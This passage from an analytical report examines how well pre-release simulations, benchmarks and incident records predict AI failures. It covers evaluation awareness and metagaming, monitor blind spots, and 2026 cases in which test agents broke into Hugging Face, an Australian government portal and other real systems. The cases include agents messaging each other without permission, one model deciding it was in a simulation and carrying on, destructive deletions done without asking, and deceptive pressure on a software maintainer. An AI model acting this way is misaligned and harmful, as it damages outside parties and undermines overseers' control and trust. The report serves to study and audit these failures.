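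Violent wrongdoing shows the same pattern. GPT-5.2's simulated rate was 6.2 on the older openings and 26.2 on its own openings. In both cases, the simulation and the benchmark had forecast a fall, but the production rate rose. A method that replays old conversations can't predict changes in what people ask.

### Whether a model can tell that it is a test

Williams and colleagues also measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2. They gave one copy of the model a record of what another copy had done and asked whether it came from real use or a test. It classified 5.38% of production conversations as tests, compared with 5.12% of simulated ones and between 98.9% and 100% of the traditional tests. The traditional tests included ordinary coding and mathematics benchmarks and exercises designed to provoke scheming.

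The model seems to have identified the tests from obvious features of their format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". In many of the production conversations it misclassified, users were trying out its abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it unprompted, let alone change its behaviour. The researchers therefore searched the models' written reasoning for statements that the model was undergoing a safety test and for *metagaming*, or reasoning about how someone will monitor or grade the answer.

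| Source of conversations | Judged to be tests | Reasoning mentions a safety test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulation | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |

In the tests for scheming and reward hacking, a monitor also judged that these thoughts influenced the model's decisions more than they did in simulated conversations. This is good evidence that replaying real conversations largely avoids the problem, so a model that behaves well only when it notices a test should behave in the simulation much as it does with users.

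But it doesn't explain why the simulation beat Challenging Prompts, which also consists of real user prompts and wasn't among the traditional tests in this comparison. That benchmark probably did worse because it overrepresents cases where earlier models failed and because a perfect score leaves no room for further change.

### Coding agents inside OpenAI

An agent's work is much harder to replay than a chat. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls that read or change files, and an unreleased model could do real damage if its calls reached live systems. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second language model simulate each tool's response. They gave this second model the original record of the task, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

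They tested this on about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI employees. A judge model saw a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and had to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the tool simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% of the time when the simulator had all of them. A judge that couldn't tell the two apart would be wrong 50% of the time. In a similar comparison for GPT-5.6 Sol, the figure was 42%.

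There is also some evidence on how accurately the simulations predict failures. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own tasks, the simulated failure rates were roughly within the margin of error of the real ones. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the simulation forecast an increase in serious misbehaviour that a user would strongly object to, such as deleting data without permission. OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored employees' real use of the model. In one case, the model couldn't find three virtual machines that a user had asked it to delete, so it ran destructive clean-up on three others without asking. OpenAI doesn't give the real rates, so outsiders can't judge how close the match was.

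The monitor that flags such behaviour can miss serious misbehaviour of a kind its instructions don't describe. According to OpenAI, an earlier version caught 97.6% of serious cases in repeated checks of 21 real transcripts. But when the researchers removed a known kind of misbehaviour from its instructions, it rated fewer than half of the serious cases of that kind as serious. A simulation graded this way could miss many cases of a new kind of misbehaviour, and the same monitor would miss them again after release.

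### Forecasts since GPT-5.4

OpenAI has continued to publish forecasts, but GPT-5.4 remains the only model whose blinded forecasts it has checked in full. The GPT-5.6 card says that the company changed its simulation so much after the GPT-5.5 card that it couldn't fairly compare those forecasts with production. The company promises to make such comparisons a priority in future.

In April, OpenAI estimated that about 56 of every 100,000 turns with GPT-5.5 would violate its harassment policy. In July, it estimated 8.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but a direct comparison of the two models found no significant difference in harassment. Most of the apparent sixfold improvement must therefore come from a change in measurement.

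To avoid this problem, the July card compares simulations of both models on the same openings, so any error that affects both equally cancels out. The only significant changes it found in harmful content were a 40% rise in disallowed sexual content and a fall of roughly 40% in bad answers about mental health. OpenAI used a lenient threshold, which would produce about one false alarm for every ten kinds of failure tested, so one of these two changes may be due to chance.

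The benchmark results in the same card differ from the simulation's forecasts. On Challenging Prompts, the new model did slightly better on sexual content but clearly worse on gore, for which the simulation forecast no significant change. On a test of long conversations about mental health, unsafe answers dropped from 18% to 0.9%, a far larger fall than the simulation forecast for real use. Measuring production rates with the July method would show which prediction was closer.

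OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports another simulation, on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of that drop could come from weaker detection, because OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely to write incriminating information in its reasoning, which OpenAI's monitors rely on. But weaker detection probably isn't the whole explanation, because OpenAI found this change in Astra's reasoning mainly in tests that told it to evade monitoring, and other alignment tests also favoured Astra.

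### What the forecasts are checked against

A successful forecast shows that a grader flags real answers about as often as simulated ones, not that the grader is right. If the grader misses half of all manipulative answers in both simulation and production, the forecast will still look accurate. The grader's labels also don't measure harm.

OpenAI also built the models, wrote the policies, chose the grader and holds the data. Filing the forecasts publicly in advance limits how far it could adjust them later, but nobody outside the company can draw another sample and repeat the production measurements. Press coverage has added little scrutiny. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* repeated the figures of 92% and 54% for direction without saying that they came from 13 cases, and it left out the failure to beat "no change".

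The main study leaves out business, API and Codex traffic, so its results may not apply to the settings where models act most independently. It also simulates only one answer per conversation, so it could miss harm that builds up over many messages. In early experiments, however, simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts.

The method also can't forecast how misusers will respond to a safer model. The openings contain only what misusers wrote to the old model, so any extra attempts they make after a refusal will appear in production but not in the simulation.

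#### New and rare failures

The method is meant to find new failures before users do, as well as forecast known ones. Williams and colleagues predicted that no new kind of misalignment would appear in more than about 0.003% of GPT-5.4's ChatGPT turns, and their audit of production conversations found none. The prediction rests on the assumption that the audit would catch anything that appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 conversations.

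The main evidence for that assumption is calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1. The researchers found in retrospect that their audit would have caught it before release. This result is encouraging but covers only one fairly common failure, and the simulation later underestimated that same failure by a factor of 21 for GPT-5.4.

Simulating deployment can't reliably detect rare catastrophes. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. If a failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of a million has about a 10% chance of including a case. Researchers could sample riskier conversations more heavily and correct for this afterwards, but that helps only if they can guess which conversations are risky. OpenAI therefore recommends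 the method as a supplement to red-teaming and tests of extreme cases.

### A version for outsiders

Researchers without access to production data can run the simulation on WildChat, a set of conversations with older OpenAI models from 2023 and 2024. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) had five OpenAI models write the next answer for about 100,000 WildChat openings. They then compared the models' failure rates with the failure rates in production, which only OpenAI could supply.

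The forecasts were rough but informative. In the main study, which used three of the models, forecasts from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, and those from OpenAI's recent conversations by 1.75. WildChat forecasts correctly ranked the failure rates of two models 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Across all five models, 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the production rate. So if the WildChat forecast is 10 failures per 100,000 answers, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 110. Forecasts this rough can separate common failures from rare ones, but they can't verify that a new model halved a failure rate.

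Outsiders usually can't see a model's full reasoning either. When Sheahan and Carroll hid it from the grader, the average error for the misalignment failures grew only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. The error roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty, which a grader can't detect from a confident answer alone.

The forecasts were again least accurate for agentic work. Six failures relate most closely to it, including false statements about tools and claims to have finished a task. Sheahan and Carroll report that errors on these six were about 37 times larger than on the rest. This is hard to reconcile with an average error of 3.6 for the eight misalignment failures, which include all six. They may have averaged the two figures differently, with one extreme error dominating the larger figure. WildChat is clearly a poor source for such failures in any case, because about two thirds of the conversations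 in the sample have at most two user messages and 3% consist only of a greeting.

#### Agreement with Petri

Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to compare 15 models from four companies. GPT-5.4 Thinking judged whether each answer contained anything misaligned, without a fixed list of failures. They compared the ranking with published scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for automated audits of the kind that Leike described. For the 11 models that appeared in both, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.973 and put 53 of the 55 pairs in the same order.

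This is surprising because Petri uses invented scenarios to provoke deception and other dangerous behaviour, while most WildChat conversations are short and ordinary. Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations but don't know which is right. WildChat may pick up a general tendency towards safe behaviour that also shows in dangerous situations. Or Petri's overall score may depend largely on ordinary failures, such as inventing facts or following instructions badly, and so reveal less about dangerous behaviour than its scenarios suggest.

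If the second explanation is right, falling Petri scores are weaker evidence of progress on serious misalignment. A model could improve its overall score by inventing fewer facts without becoming any less likely to deceive its overseers. Separate scores for ordinary and dangerous failures would help tell the explanations apart.

The models' ages could also produce some of the agreement. If newer models tend to do better on both measures, the rankings will match even when the measures have little else in common. Comparing only models released at around the same time would reduce this effect. The judge is an OpenAI model, so it may favour answers that follow OpenAI's policies. Sheahan and Carroll repeated the ranking with o3 as the judge and got almost the same order, but o3 is an OpenAI model too. They had no production data from the other companies, so the 0.973 measures agreement between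 two tests, and neither ranking has been checked against failures in use across companies.

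## Individual incidents and the delay before they are known

Samples of production traffic and replayed conversations both miss failures that happen only once in several million uses. People usually learn of such a failure, if at all, from a single incident. In July 2026, for example, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. By the end of September, the public had learned of other break-ins by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, some of which had happened months earlier.

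### What one case can prove

One well-documented incident refutes the claim that a model never does something, but not the weaker claim that the failure has become rarer. A model that attacks an outside system in one run out of a million would get a perfect score on a benchmark of 1,000 tasks 99.9% of the time, and would still cause about ten incidents in 10 million runs.

A single incident also provides very little information about the failure rate, even when exposure is known. If exactly one failure occurred in a million runs and any other would have been detected, the 95% interval for the rate is 0.025 to 5.6 per million, so the upper end is about 220 times the lower. Without a figure for exposure, the rate cannot be estimated from the incident.

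An investigation can show the conditions under which the failure occurred. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the break-in to a security test called ExploitGym, whose 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These made up 22% of the test, but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an unauthorised message board during the incident. Agents stuck on a task kept going and took bigger and bigger risks. A benchmark that uses only tasks that agents can solve to check whether they respect limits would probably have missed this behaviour.

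A lack of known incidents means little unless someone has looked for them. Until late July 2026, Anthropic knew of no case in which Claude had broken into a real company during a test, but it had not searched for one. It then searched the records of 141,006 test runs. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), six of those runs had reached the real systems of three organisations.

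### Five cases and their dates

The Anthropic and Google incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The test machines were supposed to be cut off from the internet but weren't, and the models attacked real companies. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the fictional company in Google's test had the same name as a real one.

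In the Medicare incident, OpenAI had asked an agent to research public spending on medicine in Australia as part of an internal test. When the agent couldn't get some of the data, it gained access to non-public files on a government statistics portal. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

The mildest case in the table is one of six that OpenAI disclosed together in September. A model that couldn't find a source for its answer uploaded a file to a public hosting service and tried to cite the file, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*.

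The table uses US dates. Where only the month is known, the range covers the whole month, and "late July" means 21 to 31 July.

| Incident | Happened (2026 unless stated) | Developer knew | Became public | Days until developer knew | Days from then until public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 21 July | 9 | 1 |
| OpenAI: Medicare portal | 18 June | 11 August | 23 September | 54 | 43 |
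| Anthropic: earliest of three break-ins | April | 24 July | 30 July | 85–114 | 6 |
| Google: three break-ins | May | Late July | 18 September | 51–91 | 49–59 |
| OpenAI: uploaded file | October 2025 | 25 May (probably) | 16 September | 206–236 | 114 |

The date of 25 May is uncertain. It comes from Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*, which lists a very similar upload as discovered that day but doesn't give the date of the upload itself.

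The five cases took about 10, 97, 105, 125 and 335 days from event to publication, using the midpoint of each range, with a median of 15 weeks. In at least four of them, the developer took longer to learn of the incident than to make it public afterwards. The same is probably true of the fifth, Google's, but the ranges for its two delays overlap.

#### Why the Hugging Face case surfaced so quickly

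Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, that it had detected the break-in itself earlier that week, largely with its own AI tools. That was five days after the attack began, and OpenAI didn't yet know that its agents were responsible. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some login credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

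Hugging Face detected the intrusion into its systems, but the other three victims for which this is known did not. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations its models had broken into, and neither had detected the activity. Australia's government systems also missed the Medicare intrusion, and the prime minister said an investigation would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) points out that Hugging Face is an AI company that uses AI for its defence, which may have made detection easier, and that other victims may still be unknown.

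Even the 10-day delay in this case depends on which event is counted as the start. OpenAI's timeline shows agents leaving each other messages without permission on 12 May, and an OpenAI team saw some of this activity in late May. The managers who dealt with a related outage in early July didn't know how significant it was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. The message board became public at a security conference on 5 August, 85 days after the first message, so the delay was much longer for the unauthorised communication between agents than for the break-in.

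Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse only the events of 7 to 13 July. The public record of the preceding eight weeks depends on OpenAI's own account.

#### Where 97 days went in the Medicare case

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the case from emails and text messages that the government tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI's security team had documented the intrusion 54 days after it happened. OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, 29 days later, by writing to an email address meant for tip-offs from the public. The agency opened the email almost 36 hours later, and the government announced the breach two weeks after the email arrived.

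TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* and much of the press put the delay before OpenAI told Australia at 84 days. That figure counts from a US date to an Australian one, and with both dates in the same country's time, the delay was 83 days.

OpenAI attributed the gap between discovery and notice to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Some checking is reasonable, since a false alarm would waste the victim's time. But Anthropic notified its tester and the organisations it could reach three days after finding its incidents, so a month was not unavoidable. (Whether the law required either company to report these incidents is a separate question.)

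### How one disclosure led to others

The five cases became public within ten weeks of each other, and much of that clustering comes from when people searched. The clustering does not by itself show that models suddenly became more dangerous that summer.

OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face attack on 21 July. Anthropic said this announcement prompted it to start searching its own test records two days later. By the next day it had found all three incidents, which had been in its logs for up to 16 weeks. Irregular, an outside company that also tests other developers' models, had run the tests, and it told the developers concerned in late July. One of them, Google, confirmed its three incidents in September, after the Wall Street Journal had reported them.

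OpenAI also searched old records and found the Medicare intrusion. Its review covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", according to documents cited by Information Age. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post based on press reports and OpenAI's statements, says the company carried out the review in response to the Hugging Face incident.

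The other five incidents that OpenAI disclosed on 16 September bring the total to 14. At least eight of them happened before July, but none was public by then. A plot by publication date would show none through June, four in July and ten in September. Plotting them by the date they happened would remove most of that surge. Incident databases can make this difficult. The OECD's entry *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) is dated 1 September, but the events it covers happened between April and July and had been public since 30 July.

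The incidents also aren't independent. Irregular confirmed that Google's had the same cause on Irregular's side as those at other developers, so Irregular's faulty set-up accounts for at least six of the 14. *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*, by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, reviewed the first two disclosures and concluded that they did not establish an industry pattern. The later disclosures show that the problem was not confined to one developer, but they are much weaker evidence that it was growing.

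Counting incidents per developer would be worse still, because a company that has never searched its logs will have a better record than Anthropic, which has. Comparing incidents found per run searched would be fairer. Anthropic found six such runs out of 141,006, or 4.3 per 100,000. In four of the six, Claude attacked the same organisation in the same exercise, so it is safer to count three incidents, or 2.1 per 100,000, with a 95% interval from about 0.4 to 6.2. This rate is still hard to apply elsewhere, because Anthropic counted every run in which Claude could have obtained internet access and doesn't say in how many the connection was actually open. If it was open in only 1,000 runs, Claude broke into real systems in six of those 1,000.

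The delays in the table are probably too short, because the table includes only incidents that have been found. A break-in from May 2026 that is discovered in 2028 would have a delay of about two years, but it isn't in the table yet. The delays are also a poor basis for estimating how many recent incidents are still missing, because a search in one week of July uncovered all of Anthropic's incidents, regardless of their age.

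### Tests that reached the real world

All 14 incidents appear to have arisen while developers were training or testing models, not while customers were using released products, so any failure rate based on production traffic would miss them. They are also weak evidence of how often customers' agents do such things. Anthropic had switched off the filters and monitoring that protect its released models, and it says these would have blocked the attacks. OpenAI's tests also ran with reduced safeguards.

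The incidents do provide evidence about the models. Anthropic's models had received their usual safety training, and Claude Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 behaved quite differently from each other. Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four runs. It eventually recognised in all four that the company was real, but it never stopped for that reason. Mythos 5 noted that its plan would be unacceptable on the real internet, then convinced itself that it was in a simulation and carried on. An unreleased research model stopped once it realised that its target was real, and Google's Gemini did the same in its tests.

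Anthropic regards these incidents as closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, since its prompts had told the models that they had no internet access. The Institute for Security and Technology puts more weight on Mythos 5 carrying on after its reasoning had flagged a problem. The faulty set-up explains how Opus 4.7 reached a real company, but not why it continued after recognising that the company was real. Its behaviour is therefore a counterexample to any claim that the model stops when it knows it is doing real damage.

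Mythos 5 behaved worse because it mistook the real world for a capture-the-flag exercise, where the task is to attack. This differs from the usual worry about evaluation awareness, which is that a model behaves better when it recognises a test.

#### What earlier tests had suggested

Jan Leike had reported that agentic misalignment was essentially zero in automated audits of Anthropic's models since Sonnet 4.5. Opus 4.7, a later model, knowingly attacked a real company in pursuit of a goal. This doesn't show that the audit result was wrong, because the audits test for behavior such as blackmail to avoid a shutdown, whereas Opus 4.7 was carrying out an attack that its instructions had asked for, on the wrong target. But the audit result didn't mean that the model wouldn't harm outsiders while pursuing a task.

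OpenAI's pre-release evidence on GPT-5.6 Sol was less reassuring, and it held up better. Based on a simulation of coding work, the company had forecast that Sol would overstep its users' wishes in serious ways more often than its predecessor. In July, Sol agents took part in the Hugging Face incident and copied some private test data into a public dataset. The forecast concerned a different kind of work, so the incident matches it only in general direction. An internal research model did most of the damage. OpenAI never intended to release that model, and system cards accompany releases, so presumably no published score existed for the incident to contradict.

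In the three Anthropic incidents, the oldest model behaved worst and the newest behaved best. Anthropic says this pattern is consistent with progress, but warns that these are isolated incidents and not a controlled comparison. Each model faced a different exercise, and even if a model's age made no difference, the newest would have come out best one time in three.

On 4 August, the UK's AI Security Institute reported 17 unsanctioned actions in its own cyber tests. Mythos 5 took 15 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent used fake online identities to pressure the maintainer of a software project into accepting malicious code. The maintainer recognised the deception and refused. These counts can't be used to compare the models without knowing how many runs each model had and how many of the 17 actions came from the same run.

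### Newer models before the reports arrive

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that a model stays at the top of its capability index for a median of about seven weeks. The median delay in the table is 15 weeks, so the leading model has typically changed twice by the time an incident becomes public. Only the Hugging Face case became public faster than that.

In the weeks after a release, when a developer is likely to point to its new benchmark scores, news reports of failures will therefore mostly be about older models. Critics may blame the new model for those failures, and its developer may cite the new model's lack of reported failures as confirmation of the scores, but neither would have any evidence about the new model.

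Harm that builds up over many conversations can take even longer to become known. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and died by suicide in April 2025. His parents found the conversations afterwards and sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025, more than four months after he died and about 11 months after he started using ChatGPT. They alleged that the chatbot had encouraged him. OpenAI denies that it caused his death.

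Raine had used GPT-4o, which OpenAI had replaced with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default model 19 days before his parents sued. The case therefore couldn't show whether GPT-5's gains on self-harm benchmarks were real. Raine's conversations also lasted about seven months, during which OpenAI updated GPT-4o several times. When a harm takes that long to develop, even a complete transcript may not show which version of the model was responsible.

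## What developers disclose and what the law makes them report

Most gaps in field data are facts that only the developer knows, such as how many conversations a model had or when a new filter went live. An outsider checking a benchmark gain would need four kinds of information about both the old model and the new one.

| What an outsider needs | What can go wrong without it | Closest published figures |
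|---|---|---|
| Exposure for each model version | More use looks like more failures per use | OpenAI's user and message totals for ChatGPT as a whole |
| User mix for each version | A shift towards agents hides a real improvement | OpenAI's and Anthropic's studies of what people use their chatbots for |
| Failure rates, with sample sizes and the grader's errors | False alarms swamp rare failures | OpenAI's production rates for four GPT-5 models; Anthropic's disempowerment rates for one week |
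| Dates of changes in policy, filters and detection | A new filter looks like a better model | Anthropic's count of child-protection reports by detection method |

No developer appears to publish all four for any model. OpenAI comes closest with the production rates from Williams and colleagues, but those are shares of all turns, so they can change because the model changed or because users asked for different things. Anthropic reports how many accounts it bans but not its total number of accounts. Google, Meta and xAI don't seem to have published comparable failure rates for their chatbots. In its card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI compares the model with its predecessor on simulated coding tasks from inside the company, which is weak evidence of failure rates among customers.

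The Foundation Model Transparency Index, an academic project that scores developers on how much they disclose, gave them an average of 58 out of 100 in 2024 and 40 in 2025. The scores aren't strictly comparable because the index added companies and changed its indicators in 2025, and some of the drop may come from harder criteria. The 2025 edition found developers especially secretive about how people use their models after release and what effects that use has.

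Developers also commit to little in their safety policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the policies of 12 companies on 65 criteria, many adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's 34%. One group of criteria covers risk analysis, including whether a company commits to measurable indicators that its safeguards work. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion in this group would score only 39%. The scores measure written commitments, so a company may collect more evidence than it promises to.

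OpenAI's safety framework reportedly lists jailbreaks seen in past deployments (prompts that got round a model's safeguards) as possible evidence of how well safeguards work. Such field data could be used to check benchmark gains, but OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a rate for these jailbreaks.

### Reasons for withholding data

Developers have four main reasons to withhold usage data: privacy, security, commercial secrecy and legal exposure. Most of these are better reasons to withhold conversations than totals.

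Privacy is the easiest to deal with. A statement that a model failed 49 times in 49 million conversations identifies nobody. A very small count could identify someone, for example if it covered one town for one day, but a developer can add a little random noise before publishing. *Differential privacy* is a mathematical method for choosing how much noise to add. If each user can add at most one failure to the count, a common setting (ε = 1) requires noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4. A count of 49 already varies by about 7 through chance, and the noise raises this only to $\sqrt{7^2 + 1.4^2} \approx 7.1$. If one user could add ten failures, the noise would have to be ten times larger, which is twice the chance variation. Counting users who experienced a failure is therefore better than counting failures.

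Security is a more serious concern for some of the figures. If a developer revealed that its live monitoring catches 80% of fraud and only 30% of malware requests, attackers would learn where they were least likely to get caught. A failure rate wouldn't show them how to cause the failure, and the grader that measures it doesn't have to be the system that monitors users. Williams and colleagues, for instance, used GPT-5 Thinking to grade sampled answers. A developer could publish a separate grader's error rates without revealing how well its live monitoring works, and could wait a few months before announcing changes to its filters.

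Exposure by model version is commercially sensitive, because it shows competitors how quickly customers adopt a new model. But a failure rate from a random sample doesn't reveal total traffic, and even an outsider working from an incident database needs only the growth in use. If $N$ is the number of recorded incidents and $E$ is exposure, and the reporting probability hasn't changed, then

$$\frac{r_1}{r_0} = \frac{N_1 / N_0}{E_1 / E_0}$$

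If incidents rise from 20 to 30 while use triples, the failure rate has halved. The developer would only have to disclose that use tripled. That would still reveal how fast use is growing, but AI companies often willingly announce growth when it reflects well on them.

#### Legal exposure

Publishing totals leaves a company much more exposed to lawsuits than publishing rates. In the production data, GPT-5.2 gave unsafe answers about self-harm in 5 of every 100,000 turns. If the model had handled a billion turns, anyone who knew that total could calculate that it had given 50,000 unsafe answers. A lawyer could then use that figure as evidence that the company knew about them.

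On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and related incidents. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the state's case draws partly on OpenAI's own disclosures. The state is seeking damages and a court order against further violations. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has found.

But silence is also legally risky. California accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about how unsafe its products are and of stonewalling the state's investigation. Publishing honest failure rates would make it harder to sue a company for hiding its failures, though it would also make the company easier to sue over the failures themselves. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggests a *safe harbour*, a rule that protects companies from liability arising from what they report. Such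 a rule would remove much of the reason for withholding data, although victims would object if it also stopped them from using the reports in court.

According to the state's suit, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, more than it had disclosed publicly. The rate depends on exposure, meaning the number of runs those cases came from. OpenAI's search of its old records covered billions of runs. The rate would be below one in 10 million if the 80 cases came from all of those runs, but 2% if they came from 4,000 security tests.

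### Incident reporting laws

Laws can compel developers to report incidents they would rather not disclose. As of December 2026, the main examples are California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315 and the EU's AI Act. These laws are mainly meant to alert authorities to serious harm, which limits what the reports can show about a benchmark gain.

#### California

SB 53 applies to developers of *frontier models*, which are general-purpose models trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations, according to Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53*. These developers must report any "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. The law firm O'Melveny notes that members of the public can report incidents too.

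The definition is narrow. Theft of a model or loss of control over it counts only if someone dies or is injured. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, and an analysis for the California Assembly described such risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The only trigger that doesn't require harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. The deception must occur outside a test meant to provoke it and must show a materially higher catastrophic risk.

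Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The attack caused no known injuries, which probably explains the decision. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader bill by the same senator, Scott Wiener, in 2024. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that Wiener thinks Newsom should have signed it.

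If hundreds of agents can break into another company without triggering a report, the number of reports will be almost useless for measuring ordinary failures. Even if developers comply fully, there will probably be few or no reports in most years, which is far too few to detect even a halving of the failure rate.

The public will also see little of each report. From 2027, the office will publish a yearly summary that anonymises and combines the incidents, according to Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025). The summary must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety, according to the text reproduced by Counsel Stack. Anonymising the reports protects developers, but it also removes the model's name, so nobody can compare an incident with a benchmark score. An incident from early in one year may not appear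 until the next, and the developer will probably have replaced the model by then.

According to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, large developers also send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, by default every three months. These summaries could cover the kind of testing that led to the 2026 break-ins, but they don't count failures.

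SB 53 makes developers publish a report with each new frontier model. The report must include the release date, supported languages and intended uses, and large developers must add the results of their catastrophic-risk assessments. Developers don't have to disclose how much people use the model. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the law as a way to generate evidence for later policy and concludes that California still has to ensure the government receives enough information on serious incidents.

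#### The European Union

Under the EU's AI Act, providers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. "Serious" covers deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure and violations of fundamental rights. A code of practice, which companies can sign to demonstrate compliance, adds serious cybersecurity breaches to this list. Under the code, a first report is due within two days for disrupted infrastructure, five for a cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other harm.

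OpenAI did notify EU authorities of the Hugging Face attack, according to GovAI's September 2026 policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. The attack would therefore be included in a count of European reports but not Californian ones. Differences between the two totals would mostly reflect how each jurisdiction defines a reportable incident.

The reports go to authorities, who don't have to publish them. The Act has a separate reporting duty for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) points out that those reports don't go to the public either. The EU has postponed its main rules for high-risk systems until at least December 2027.

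#### New York, Illinois and Congress

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, it gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days under California's SB 53. A new state agency in New York will monitor the incidents. Both laws target critical harms from frontier models.

A short reporting deadline reduces only the delay after a company notices an incident. In the Medicare case, OpenAI took 54 days to find the intrusion and another 29 to tell the Australian agency. Had a 72-hour rule applied, it would have cut the second delay to three days, and the agency would have learned of the intrusion after 57 days instead of 83.

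Illinois's SB 315 is the first US law to require third-party safety auditors, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact to protect* (2026). Audits might be a better check on benchmark gains than incident reports are. An auditor with access to a developer's logs could draw a random sample of conversations and check the published failure rate without revealing the conversations to anyone else. This would require audits to cover failures in use as well as the company's safety procedures.

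None of these laws appears to make developers publish exposure data, and the state laws may not last. The blog post *Congress moves at tech pace* reports that a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would override state rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting, including the laws of all three states.

### AI incidents in company filings

Companies listed on US stock exchanges have an older duty to tell investors about *material* risks, meaning those that a reasonable investor would consider important. Unlike California's incident reports, their filings are public and name the company. Two studies from late 2026 checked how many known AI incidents appear in them.

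In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) started with 1,389 incidents in the AI Incident Database from 2019 to 2026. They could link 307 to 21 listed US companies, then searched each company's filings from the 12 months after each incident.

| Strongest disclosure in the filings | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| Only a lawsuit or other legal consequence | 3 | 1.0% |
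| Only general language about that kind of technology or harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

The few incidents that companies disclosed tended to have cost a lot of money or led to formal legal action. Disclosed losses included about $304 million at the property company Zillow and $478 million at Cruise, General Motors' self-driving subsidiary. The study found no sign that companies disclosed severe incidents more often than minor ones, but seven disclosures are too few to tell. Even if severe incidents had been three times as likely to appear in filings, the study would have had only a 23% chance of detecting the difference.

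The search may have missed some disclosures. As a check, the researchers read all the relevant filings for 40 of the 300 incidents with no specific disclosure and found no missed disclosures. That result is still consistent with a miss rate of up to about 7%, or roughly 20 overlooked disclosures among the 300. The true number could therefore be several times the seven found, but it would still be a small share of the 307 incidents.

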